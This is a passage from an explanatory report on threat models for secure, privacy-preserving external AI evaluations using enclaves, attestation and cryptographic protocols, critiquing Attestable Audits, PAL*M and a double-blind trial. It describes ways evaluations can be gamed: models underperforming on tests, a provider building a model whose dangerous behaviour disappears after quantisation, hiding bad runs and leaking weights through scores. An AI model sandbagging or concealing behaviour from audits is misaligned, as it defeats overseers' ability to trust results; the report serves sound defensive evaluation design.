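# Threat models for secure AI evaluation: the adversaries considered and the limits of what a protected environment can guarantee

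## What a threat model for an AI evaluation must specify

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or whether it refuses dangerous requests. In an external evaluation, an organisation other than the developer runs the test, so that regulators, customers and the public need not rely on the developer's own account. A secure evaluation runs the test on protected hardware, or with cryptographic proofs, so that each side keeps its secrets and outsiders can still believe the result. How much protection this gives depends on the threat model, which is a statement of what the system protects, which adversaries it protects against, what those adversaries can do, and what the designers assume to be true.

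The provider's secrets are the model and its weights (the numbers learned in training), and the evaluator's are the test questions and scoring code. If the evaluator sends its questions through the provider's application programming interface (API), the provider's servers receive every question in readable form. If the provider instead copies the weights to the evaluator's machines, it hands over its most valuable asset, which attackers could then steal from either organisation.

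Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this mutual privacy problem using sets. Let K_p be the information that the provider wants to keep from the evaluator, and N_e the information that the evaluator needs from the provider. A privacy problem exists when the two overlap (K_p ∩ N_e ≠ ∅). It is mutual when the evaluator also wants to keep back information that the provider needs (K_e ∩ N_p ≠ ∅). Evaluators can do more with internal activations, training data or a version of the model without safeguards, and providers guard all of these. The overlap on the evaluator's side is less direct. A provider may not need to read the evaluator's questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and handles secrets carefully. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluation,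 which reveals the questions. A design that gives the provider this assurance without such monitoring removes much of the conflict.

As of 2025, the usual arrangements favoured the provider, because external evaluators mostly worked through provider-run APIs under voluntary agreements from which the provider could withdraw. Some providers offer customers a promise to store nothing ("zero data retention"), but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether external evaluations use this option or whether an outsider could verify it. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, kept their fully private questions away from OpenAI's o3 model. They tested it on a "semi-private" set, which they accept the risk of exposing to commercial APIs.

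There is a case for letting the provider see the evaluation. After the evaluation group now called METR audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but argue that giving evaluators deeper access would recover many of the benefits, though evaluators would have to rediscover some things the provider already knows. That seems right for questions that must stay secret to be useful, but less clearly right for exploratory work, where the provider's engineers often know best where to look.

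### Who could cheat, and what for

| Party | What it holds | What it could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, details of safeguards | A better score, through training on the questions, tuning to the metric or submitting a model other than the one it sells |
| Evaluator | Questions, scoring code, methods | A copy of the weights or of trade secrets; a score that suits its funders |
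| Host (whoever operates the machines) | Hardware, system software, network | Either side's secrets; the power to alter or stop a run |
| Hardware vendor | Chip designs, firmware, signing keys | The power to vouch for a fake protected environment |
| Insider | Legitimate access inside any of the above | Weights or questions to sell; a falsified result |
| Relying party (regulator, customer, public) | The decision that rests on the result | Usually nothing; a false result harms it |

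Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a well-known precedent for the provider's motive. Its cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and the emission controls worked less well outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues draw the comparison and add that an AI developer would not need a detector, because it usually knows when a test takes place and keeps control of the system. Knowing the metric can be enough for a provider to inflate its result. If the evaluator reports only the share of true cases that a classifier catches, the provider can make the classifier flag more cases overall and let the false alarms rise.

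One organisation may fill several of these roles. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document on checking the state of distant machines, and it allows roles and entities to combine in any way. In an API-based test, the provider is also the host. A cloud company that rents out the machines may also sell competing models. A guarantee that the host learns nothing "unless it colludes with the provider" is worthless where the two are one company, so a threat model has to name the organisations as well as the roles.

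Trust in a single organisation also varies by task. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for proprietary models that run on someone else's machines, lists what each of seven parties controls, what the others trust it for and what they do not trust it with. For example, the other parties trust the platform operator to keep the service available and launch it correctly, but not with unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory.

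### Five properties that come apart

Secrecy of the weights means that nobody outside the provider learns them. The threat model must specify how far the secrecy extends, because ordinary outputs can reveal part of the secret. Bucknall and colleagues point to attacks that recover a model's hidden dimension, a detail of its architecture, from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Those probabilities also make an evaluator's statistics more precise, so the provider and the evaluator have to negotiate access to them.

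Keeping the tests secret means protecting the questions and often the methods and metrics too. A leaked question can end up in training data, and a model can then answer it from memory, so a correct answer no longer demonstrates ability. Questions about cyberattacks or other security matters may also be dangerous in themselves.

Integrity of the run means that the reported result came from the stated model and test, and that nobody altered the model, the test or the score. The model's identity is hard to verify, since a provider could submit one version for testing and sell another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that among the labels providers attach to their API responses, the same "system fingerprint" appeared on different models, so a customer cannot use such a label to confirm which model answered.

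Protecting secrets inside the machine does not limit what its output reveals. Even if the computer is perfectly sealed, releasing a full transcript would reveal the questions. The parties therefore need an agreed permitted output, such as a single score, and an upper bound on how much that output can reveal about each secret. Calculating the bound is a separate problem.

Containment concerns the actions of the model under test, which may have tools such as a command line, a web browser, or other programs. Encrypted memory keeps the host from reading what is inside, but it does not stop a program inside from sending traffic out. Software builds raise the same two problems. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system in which protected hardware shields a build program from the host, and a separate sandbox shields that program from the code it is building. An evaluation of a capable agent needs both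 protections, and the host that the parties do not trust with secrets may also control the network.

Such lists usually omit availability. Anyone who controls the machine's power can stop a test, and NVIDIA does not guarantee protection against denial of service.

### The ideal trusted party

A list of forbidden outcomes is a poor definition of security because nobody can tell when the list is complete. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) sets out the standard alternative, which comes from the branch of cryptography in which several parties compute a joint result from inputs they hide from one another.

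Imagine an incorruptible third party. The provider gives it the model M and the evaluator gives it the test T. It computes

R = f(M, T),

where f is the agreed procedure (run the model on the questions, score the answers), and it returns R and nothing else. Afterwards the evaluator has T and R. The provider has M and whatever part of R the rules grant it. A dishonest party could hand in a false input, but it has no other way to interfere.

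A real system has no such third party. It has a protocol, π, in which the participants exchange messages. The protocol is secure if anything that an adversary can achieve in the real system, some adversary could also achieve in the imaginary one. To make this exact, call a participant's own input, its random choices and every message that it receives its view. Suppose that the evaluator follows the rules but tries to learn about the weights. Security then requires an algorithm, the simulator Sim, that receives only T and R and produces a convincing forgery of the evaluator's view:

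Sim(T, R) ≈ View_evaluator(M, T).

The sign ≈ means that no efficient procedure can tell the two apart. If such a simulator exists, the evaluator's records contain nothing usable about M beyond what T and R reveal, because someone who never had M could have produced indistinguishable records. Protecting against a curious provider likewise requires a simulator that can reproduce the provider's view from only M and the provider's share of the result.

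An adversary that follows the rules and studies everything it receives is "honest-but-curious", or semi-honest. A provider that runs the test correctly and keeps the logs fits the description. So does an honest company whose storage thieves may later break into, which is one reason why Evans and colleagues consider the model realistic. A malicious adversary may depart from the protocol in any way, for instance by changing answers on their way to the scoring code. Here the definition requires that for every adversary A there is a simulator, controlling the same parties in the imaginary world, for which

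Real(π, A) ≈ Ideal(f, Sim)

whatever inputs the honest parties hold. Both sides of the comparison include the honest parties' outputs along with the adversary's view, so the definition covers a falsified score as well as a leaked secret.

A threat model must specify which parties may be corrupt at the same time, because colluding parties can pool what they see, and a protocol that resists each of them alone may fail against them together. For example, a secret can be encoded and split between two servers so that neither learns anything from its own half, but they can recover the whole secret by combining the halves. In an evaluation, collusion between the provider and the host deserves the most suspicion, since commercial ties between them are common.

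Even a perfect realisation of the ideal does not prevent every fraud. The imaginary third party would accept a model that the provider had prepared specially for the test, because the definition lets a dishonest party choose its input. The remedy, which lies outside the definition, is to publish a hash of the tested model (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes) and check the model in use against it. The result itself may also reveal private information. If two people securely compute the average of their salaries, no protocol can stop each of them from working out the other's salary from the result.

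A threat model must also cover a party that stops partway through. In a two-party exchange of messages, one side obtains the result first and, if malicious, can withhold the last message from the other. Most protocols against malicious adversaries allow this and provide only "security with abort", as Evans and colleagues explain. In an evaluation, a provider that sees a bad score first could stop the run and blame a technical fault, so the rules should specify who receives R first and how unfinished runs count.

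A proof of security holds only under its assumptions. Some are mathematical, such as the difficulty of breaking a cipher, and others are about the people involved. Evans and colleagues, like most of the field, consider only static corruption, in which the set of corrupt parties is fixed from the start. This model doesn't cover an employee who is bribed halfway through the test. Security against such "adaptive" corruption is harder to prove.

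### How an enclave takes the third party's place

Protected hardware offers a more direct substitute for the imaginary third party. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the enclave's memory pages are encrypted, and neither the operating system nor the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones, can read them. Confidential computing, the general name for this use of enclaves, adds the machine's own host to the list of possible attackers. Linux developers traditionally worried about attackers in ordinary user programs and some outsiders who could reach the system over a network or a USB port, according to Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux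 for x86 virtualization*.

A remote party cannot see whether the enclave exists or what runs in it, so they need evidence beyond isolation. Hardware attestation provides this evidence through a signed report of what software a machine loaded. The term also has a looser meaning in AI governance, where RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to technical assurances about a model's performance or fairness.

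1. The manufacturer arranges for each chip to hold a secret signing key, and issues certificates by which anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software or data that it loads. On many machines this happens in layers: read-only code measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel before starting it.
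3. The party that wants to check sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the nonce. The report usually also covers a public key generated inside the enclave, so that the checking party can encrypt messages that only this enclave can read.
5. The checking party verifies the signature back to the manufacturer, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurements with the values that it expects.
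6. If everything matches, it releases a decryption key to the enclave.

Birkholz and colleagues describe this kind of key release for a manufacturer that ships an encrypted machine-learning model inside a product. An evaluation needs two key releases, because the provider loads encrypted weights and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. Each checks the same report and then sends its own key. The enclave decrypts the weights and questions, runs the test and outputs an attested score, which is a score accompanied by another signed report that binds it to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

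Each step has a limit. The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old report as new, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that the measured values may date from long before the signature. A measurement covers the software as it was when it loaded, so the hash does not change if an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the running program. If the signing keys leak from the chip or the factory, an attacker can forge reports.

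The protection also depends on who controls the checking. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* proposes attestation as a fixed reference for the model under test, and states that this gives no protection against a provider that controls the attestation infrastructure from end to end. If the provider writes the software, publishes the expected hash, operates the checking service and owns the machine, the relying party has little more than the provider's word.

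### From a hash back to source code

The difficulty in step five is establishing the expected values. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded software with a certain hash, but not what that software does. People can inspect source code, but the chip measures the machine code built from it, so someone has to show that the measured code came from the inspected source.

The classic method is the reproducible build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the product. An evaluator can then read the source, build it on its own machine, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the report. Ordinary builds fail this test. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) attributes this to unpinned dependencies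 (the build fetches whatever version of a library is current), timestamps, and the varying order in which a linker joins the pieces of a program. The solution is to pin every dependency by its hash and use tools that always give the same output.

Few TEE deployments let an outsider trace the hash in an attestation report to readable code. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments on widely used Intel and AMD technologies. It found that 91% were not reproducible, and that 80% did not supply both the source code and the reference build needed for a check. These were general deployments, and AI evaluations may do better, but an attestation report is still weak evidence that an outsider could make the check.

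When reproducing a build exactly takes too much work, the alternative is an attestable build. The build runs in an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the product. According to *Kettle*, reproducible builds keep trust to a minimum, while attestable builds avoid the work of rebuilding by trusting the hardware and its chain of signatures. The method also suits code that its owner will not publish, such as an evaluator's scoring program or a provider's inference software. *Attestable Audit* (2026) specifies a builder that takes in private source and releases only a hash of the source, a hash of the build settings, the measurement of the product and a signed report. A reviewer whom both sides accept could read the source in confidence and vouch for its hash.

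This only shifts the difficulty to the builder, which is itself a program whose measurement someone must check. *Attestable Audit* therefore requires the builder to be either open source and reproducibly buildable or available as public binaries. *Kettle* reports that a reproducible build of this first image was recommended for an earlier system but left as future work.

### What remains to be trusted

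The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. For a language model in an enclave, it normally includes the processor, the graphics chip, their firmware, the operating system inside the enclave, the inference and scoring code, and the service that releases the keys. Apache Teaclave is a platform on which one company can rent a cloud from a second, a model from a third and inference code from a fourth. Its *Threat Model* assumes that none of the four trusts the others, but that all of them trust Intel, which makes the chip.

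NVIDIA says its design protects against a host administrator who reads memory and a thief who copies weights from a disk. It does not protect against a malicious software image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the enclave, an application that logs what users send it, a corrupt key-release administrator, physical attack, or side channels, which leak information through traces such as timing and memory-access patterns. Teaclave also leaves side channels out of scope. For an evaluator, the most serious of these gaps is the malicious provider image. In NVIDIA's setting the provider defines the approved software, but in an evaluation the provider is a potential adversary, so the evaluator cannot adopt NVIDIA's threat model unchanged.

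A threat model must also specify where the machine is located, because physical possession opens up further attacks. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a checking party may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and refuse to trust an identical one on someone else's. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes in a position paper that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, takes a similar position in *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), which states that the technology is not a single control and that its benefits depend on how deeply an operator integrates it.

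A usable threat model states what each adversary can and cannot do, clearly enough that a reader can quickly tell whether it covers a new attack. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking attestation reports, is a good example. Its adversaries may control the network and run any software in the environment under attestation. The cloud company may control the host's operating system and hypervisor, but it cannot make the attestation function misreport the machine's state. No adversary controls the computer that checks the reports. *TrustMee* assumes that the code for checking each vendor's reports follows the right logic but may contain exploitable bugs.

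A threat model is hard to make complete. MITRE's public-review draft on continuous attestation (2026) describes its list of threats as "not exhaustive" and leaves practical tests of its countermeasures to future work. For AI evaluation specifically, *Attestable Audits* (2025) defines six security goals and two classes of adversary.

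## Attestable Audits: a protocol with stated goals and adversaries

Christoph Schnabl, Daniel Hugenroth, Bill Marino and Alastair Beresford of the University of Cambridge wrote *Attestable Audits* to cover a model's route from test to use. One enclave tests the model, a public log records the score, and another enclave later serves the model to users with evidence that it is the model behind the score. The evaluator agrees the test with a regulator beforehand, and the provider does not see it. The design has six goals:

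- G1, model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- G2, audit verifiability: the attestation ties each result to an approved version of the test.
- G3, confidentiality: the weights and the test stay secret.
- G4, transparency: the public can see hashes of the enclave's software image, the model and the test, and can check how the image was built.
- G5, statelessness: no trace of one user's prompts survives into another session, and no hidden channel connects the two.
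- G6, output verifiability: a user can confirm which model wrote an answer.

The network adversary, A1, can intercept, alter and forge messages. The physical and privileged adversary, A2, can copy the machine's memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state and mount side-channel attacks. Denial of service is out of scope. The published protocols omit replay prevention and key rotation, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real system would need.

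### From upload to a verified answer

Suppose a provider has a model M that is too large for the enclave, and an evaluator has test code AC and test data AD. Each of the three protocols starts with a fresh enclave, which generates a key pair and publishes an attestation covering its public key, pk, and the measurements of its software. The prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) technology for which AWS lists separate measurements of the image file, the Linux kernel with its startup code, and the application. AWS's specification of the attestation document also has optional fields for a public key, a nonce and data that the program chooses, so the document can include the protocol's own hashes.

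Anyone who wants to send a secret first checks this attestation. The sender then computes (k, c) ← Encapsulate(pk), which gives a fresh symmetric key k and an encrypted copy of it, c, that only the enclave can decrypt. The sender encrypts the secret with k and sends the ciphertext with c.

In the preparation protocol, the provider uploads M this way. The enclave quantises M, storing each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. It hashes both M and the quantised version, M_q, and signs the two hashes. It then encrypts M_q and returns it to the provider.

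The audit protocol runs in a new enclave. The provider uploads M_q, and the evaluator uploads AC and AD under a separate key. The enclave runs AC against M_q in a sandbox, using the questions in AD, and obtains a single aggregated result, R. It publishes R with an attestation and shuts down.

The serving protocol lets users check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. A third enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own opening attestation, so a user can see which model the enclave is committed to and how it scored before typing anything. The provider then uploads the model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the recorded one. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a last attestation. The user can keep this attestation as evidence, for example to show a regulator that a model that passed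 the audit gave a harmful answer.

| Attestation | Values the enclave signs, besides its software measurements | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | h(M), h(M_q) | The measured conversion code made M_q from M |
| Audit | h(M_q), h(AC + AD) and, according to the main text, R | This test gave this model the score R |
| Start of serving | pk and the two attestations above | The enclave with this key accepts only a model with the recorded hash |
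| Answer | h(M), p, x, R | This model answered p with x, and its recorded score is R |

The pseudocode for the audit doesn't match the main text. It signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result, R, separately. If a system were built this way, a network adversary could replace R with a better score on its way to the log, and the attestation would still verify. Signing a hash of the result too would fix this. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a later framework for attesting how people train, test and use large models, does this.

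The hash check at the start of serving guards against a provider that tests one model and sells another. It also means that every update to the weights needs a new audit. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by attesting only the open-source safety filter around an AI agent. The developer can then change the agent freely, but the proof no longer identifies the agent or its model.

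### What the log can and cannot fix

A transparency log is a public record that accepts new entries but makes any later change detectable. *Attestable Audits* leaves its construction open. The usual one is a Merkle tree, in which the log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs,

parent = H(left ‖ right),

and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The operator signs the root. To show that a log of a million entries contains a particular attestation, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, from which a reader can recompute the path to the root. A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, with nothing removed. Readers still need to compare roots with one another, since a dishonest operator could otherwise keep different logs for different people.

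Whoever runs the machine can keep a bad result out of the log by cutting the connection before the enclave publishes R, and can then run the test again. In the similarly titled *Attestable Audit* (October 2026), Takuma Imamura calls this problem selective disclosure, where a developer may run many audits and present only the favourable ones. He recommends that relying parties prescribe the audit configuration they require. That prevents a developer from choosing an easier test, but not from repeating the same test until the score is good. Requiring every enclave to log its start would expose the unfinished runs, but the opening attestation in *Attestable Audits* contains no model hash, so readers couldn't tell whose run had disappeared.

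Old log entries are also harder to check than new ones. According to AWS, a Nitro Enclaves certificate expires three hours after issue, so someone who reads the log a year later must confirm that the certificate was valid when the enclave signed. The log's own record of the entry's date is better evidence for this than a timestamp from the same signer. A hardware flaw causes more trouble because, as Imamura explains, when a vendor revokes a vulnerable firmware version, certificates issued under it no longer verify, and someone has to repeat the computation on a repaired machine. This could be expensive for a large evaluation.

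### The prototype and its costs

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, at 4 bits per weight inside a Nitro enclave. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), XSum (short summaries of documents), and ToxicChat (user messages, including attempts to provoke toxic replies). They repeated the tests on two ordinary CPU machines, one with the same number of cores as the enclave and one with the same hourly price. As a baseline, they ran a 16-bit version of the model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU without an enclave.

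| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour ($) | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens ($) | 5.80 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 51.4 | 52.6 | 48.6 | 58.9 |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat (%) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

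According to the paper's introduction, the prototype's benchmarks cost 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The first figure divides the enclave's price per token by that of the plain four-core machine (5.80 / 2.61). But the second divides the plain machine's price, not the enclave's, by the GPU's (2.61 / 0.12), as the paper's discussion of trade-offs makes clear. At the prices in the paper's table, running the test in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU (5.80 / 0.12).

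Nearly all of the 2.2-fold cost comes from renting a more expensive instance. The host system needs cores and memory of its own, so the enclave required an instance at twice the price. It generated tokens only about 10% more slowly than the plain machine with the same four cores. Jin and colleagues also found that price increased more than response time on Nitro. Their responses took 25% to 38% longer, but the hourly price was 18.5 times that of a small ordinary instance, mainly because the enclave had to hold its whole runtime in memory.

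The GPU's advantage is much larger. At 1.84 tokens per second, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens would take an hour and a half to answer one question. Schnabl and colleagues accept that their prototype suits small, hand-made test sets, and expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five-fold.

PAL\*M provides part of the missing measurement. Chantasantitam and colleagues evaluated Llama-3.1-8B on all 57 subjects of MMLU in 7.93 minutes, using a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX technology and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The same machine took 7.73 minutes without their hashing and attestation. The baseline also ran under TDX, so the comparison measures the time added by producing evidence but not the time added by the protected environment itself.

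The prototype's scores show that the pipeline works, but they are imprecise. With 500 questions, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way on MMLU. The three CPU configurations ran the same quantised model and still differed by four points, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling of the model's words. A provider that could discard bad runs would therefore benefit from repeating the audit. On ToxicChat, the enclave and the GPU differed by one toxic reply out of 500.

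### Do the protocols meet their goals?

G1 holds if neither the hardware nor the sandbox is compromised. The enclave hashes the weights, and the measured image includes the public model code. For G2, the public sees only a hash of the test, so users can tell that R came from the approved version only if the regulator announces the hash it approved. G2 also requires the corrected signature over R.

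For G4, Schnabl and colleagues publish the base image and build scripts so that anyone can rebuild the environment. This covers the enclave's own program, but the evaluator's secret code needs a different arrangement, such as an attestable build. According to *Kettle*, Hugenroth and Beresford helped extend attestable builds to several kinds of enclave.

G3 is the hardest goal to establish. Encryption under a key from an attested enclave keeps A1 out. Against A2, Schnabl and colleagues rely on enclave isolation and full-memory encryption, but their prototype ran on an m5.2xlarge instance. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* does not list M5 among the instance families that encrypt memory, and its *Introducing Amazon EC2 M6i instances* (2021) presents always-on memory encryption as a feature of the next generation. On this evidence, the test machine's memory was not encrypted, and someone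 who could read its memory chips would have found the weights. A newer instance would fix this, although physical attacks can defeat some encrypted memory too.

Nitro also limits which privileged adversaries the prototype can protect against. The Nitro hypervisor generates and signs the attestation document, so AWS operates the machine, isolates the enclave and vouches for it. The prototype can protect against an AWS customer with full control of the rented instance, such as the provider or the evaluator, but not against AWS itself. Schnabl and colleagues state that the parties must trust the company. The security argument contains no specific defence against the side channels and rollbacks in the definition of A2. Attestation lets users reject a vulnerable software version once someone has discovered the attack.

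The result, R, can also leak information about the model. AC is secret code with access to the model, and the protocol does not limit how much information it can put into R, so a dishonest evaluator could encode some of the weights in the digits of a score. The main safeguard is the regulator's review of AC. But in the published sequence, the provider uploads its model before the enclave receives the test, so the provider cannot first check that the hash is the approved one. During serving, a user could also extract information about the model by sending many prompts, which "Attestable Audits" acknowledges as a remaining gap.

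The protocol meets G5 by starting each session in a fresh enclave with cleared memory and no permanent storage. This adds a delay, because the model has to be copied into the enclave. Copying took up to two minutes, which the speed figures exclude. Producing evidence also takes time. In PAL\*M, one answer from Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the system hashed the 15-gigabyte model. The same overhead was small relative to a session of 50 prompts, which took 256 seconds instead of 227.

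For G6, the final attestation proves that a specific answer came from an enclave with a specific model, but not that the model would give that answer again. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes this distinction for systems that sample their words at random, where the signature establishes where an output came from but a third party cannot reproduce it from the recorded input. For a third party to reproduce the output, the enclave would also have to record the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. In a conversation, an answer may depend on everything said before it, so PAL\*M signs a hash of the session history as well as of the latest prompt.

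### The quantisation gap

According to Schnabl and colleagues, a provider that has run the preparation step can serve the full model M and offer the score of M_q as a good estimate of how M would have done. The attestations do not support this conclusion. Let s(·) be a model's score on the test. The log establishes two facts:

M_q = Quantise(M) and s(M_q) = R.

A reader also needs a bound on |s(M) − s(M_q)| to conclude that s(M) is close to R. A hash cannot provide this bound because it only identifies a file.

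The experimental support is thin. Schnabl and colleagues compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the model outside the enclave. Among valid answers, the 4-bit version scored 56.2% on MMLU and the 8-bit version 57.5%. The three versions produced 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500, respectively. These differences are small, but the comparison did not include a 16-bit version. The main experiment did, and there the enclave's 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the GPU's 16-bit model. Chance and differences in context window size may each explain part of that gap.

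Even a small average gap would be little evidence against manipulation by a dishonest provider, which chooses M and can study the conversion code in advance. The provider could try to train a model whose dangerous behaviour disappears when the enclave rounds the weights. If this worked, the audit would test the harmless version, and users of M would receive attestations that link h(M) to that version's score. Schnabl and colleagues do not test this possibility.

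The simplest remedy is to serve M_q, so that the tested and served hashes match. Another is to test M at full size on a confidential GPU, which *Attestable Audits* proposes and PAL\*M demonstrates for an eight-billion-parameter model. For models too large for one GPU, Schnabl and colleagues still expect to need a preparation step. In that case, an evaluator could run a sample of questions on both versions elsewhere and publish the difference. This would be useful evidence if the provider is honest, though weaker if the model was built to pass.

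### Several vendors: stronger results, weaker secrets

Because the protocol's guarantees depend on one hardware vendor, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step separately on several vendors' enclaves. Relying parties can then choose which attestation to trust. However, this weakens secrecy, because every enclave receives the full model and test, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak both.

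A simple calculation shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose that an attacker can break each of n vendors' enclaves with probability q, independently of the others. If a relying party requires all n results to agree, then

P(false score accepted) = qⁿ and P(secrets leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 5% and three vendors, the chance of a false score falls from 5% to about 0.01%, and the chance of a leak rises from 5% to about 14%. Real failures may be less independent, since one kind of attack can affect several vendors. A party that picks its favourite vendor gains less, because it still depends on that vendor alone.

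Agreement is harder to define in practice than in the formula, because the same quantised model's score varied by four points between machines in the prototype. The parties would need to set a tolerance in advance, and an attacker who controlled one enclave could move the score within it. The arrangement makes most sense for testing open-weight models on public questions, where there is little to leak.

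### Dishonest parties as motive and as adversary

The introduction of *Attestable Audits* mentions misaligned incentives, participants who leak data and models that deliberately underperform in tests, and G3 is partly meant to stop providers from cheating with the questions. But the paper defines its formal adversaries, A1 and A2, by their access to networks and machines, and never defines a dishonest provider or evaluator as an adversary. A2 partly covers a dishonest provider, because a provider that operates the machine has A2's powers. It does not cover a participant who cheats by supplying a harmful input through the proper channel. The main defence against that is the sandbox, which should stop malicious code in the test or the model from interfering with the enclave's own program, but does not stop a specially prepared M or an over-informative R.

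Imamura (2026) names some of these adversaries. A malicious developer may present forged, outdated or mismatched certificates, and a verifier follows the rules but tries to learn the developer's secrets. In one example, which is close to the Cambridge design, an enclave scores a secret weight file on a benchmark, and an open-source server later reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. But the audit configuration is public and an evaluator has no private input, so the protocol does not support secret questions. His implementation scans Python scripts for security flaws and does not test a language model. Because a self-hosting developer could forge certificates and a hostile host could steal code, he recommends that a neutral third party run the enclaves.

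In PAL\*M, the adversary controls the machine of the party making the claim. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked a model of their protocol with Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, and confirmed that this adversary cannot produce a false attestation under their assumptions, which exclude side channels and physical attacks. They also handle test data that stays on an untrusted disk, where the host could swap records after the enclave has hashed them. The enclave hashes each record together with its position at the moment of use and multiplies the results in a finite field,

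MSH(D) = ∏ h(dᵢ ‖ i),

so the total does not depend on the order of reading, but a substituted or misplaced record changes it. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU this raised the evaluation time by 11%. The protocol aims at integrity, however, and has the claimant's own host save the incoming inputs to disk, which does not suit an evaluator with secret questions.

Jin and colleagues assume a developer who may skip or alter a promised safety filter. They simulated changes to the filter's code, the attestation and the response, and verification caught all 210 attempts. The developer can still look for inputs that get past the filter, because its code has to be public. In each of these designs, the main adversary is the party making the claim, and the evaluator has little or nothing to hide. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) assumes that both sides have secrets to protect from each other.

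## The double-blind test of a Gemini model: provider and evaluator as each other's adversary

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for joint work on private data, tried such a test with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial, which used stand-ins for the real secrets. GPT-2, a small public language model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced UK AISI's confidential questions.

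Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented content. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks and submitted it with policies on what the code could take in, what it could release and how it could run. Both organisations read the code and signed it. An enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, then received the assets over encrypted channels, ran the code, delivered the result to the researcher and shut down. PySyft, OpenMined's open-source framework, coordinated these steps.

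With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. Trask and colleagues regard the human part as the main finding and call for research into ways to avoid it. The total covers only the call, and they don't report how long each organisation took to get internal permission.

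OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not show whether two organisations would put assets they wanted to protect into such a machine. The trial also had technical gaps. The researcher could see the whole architecture of GPT-2, which a provider would want to hide in a commercial model. Both sides also read all the code, which is impossible when the code is a trade secret. Large models run on clusters of GPUs, where the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model.

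### Why evaluators hide their questions

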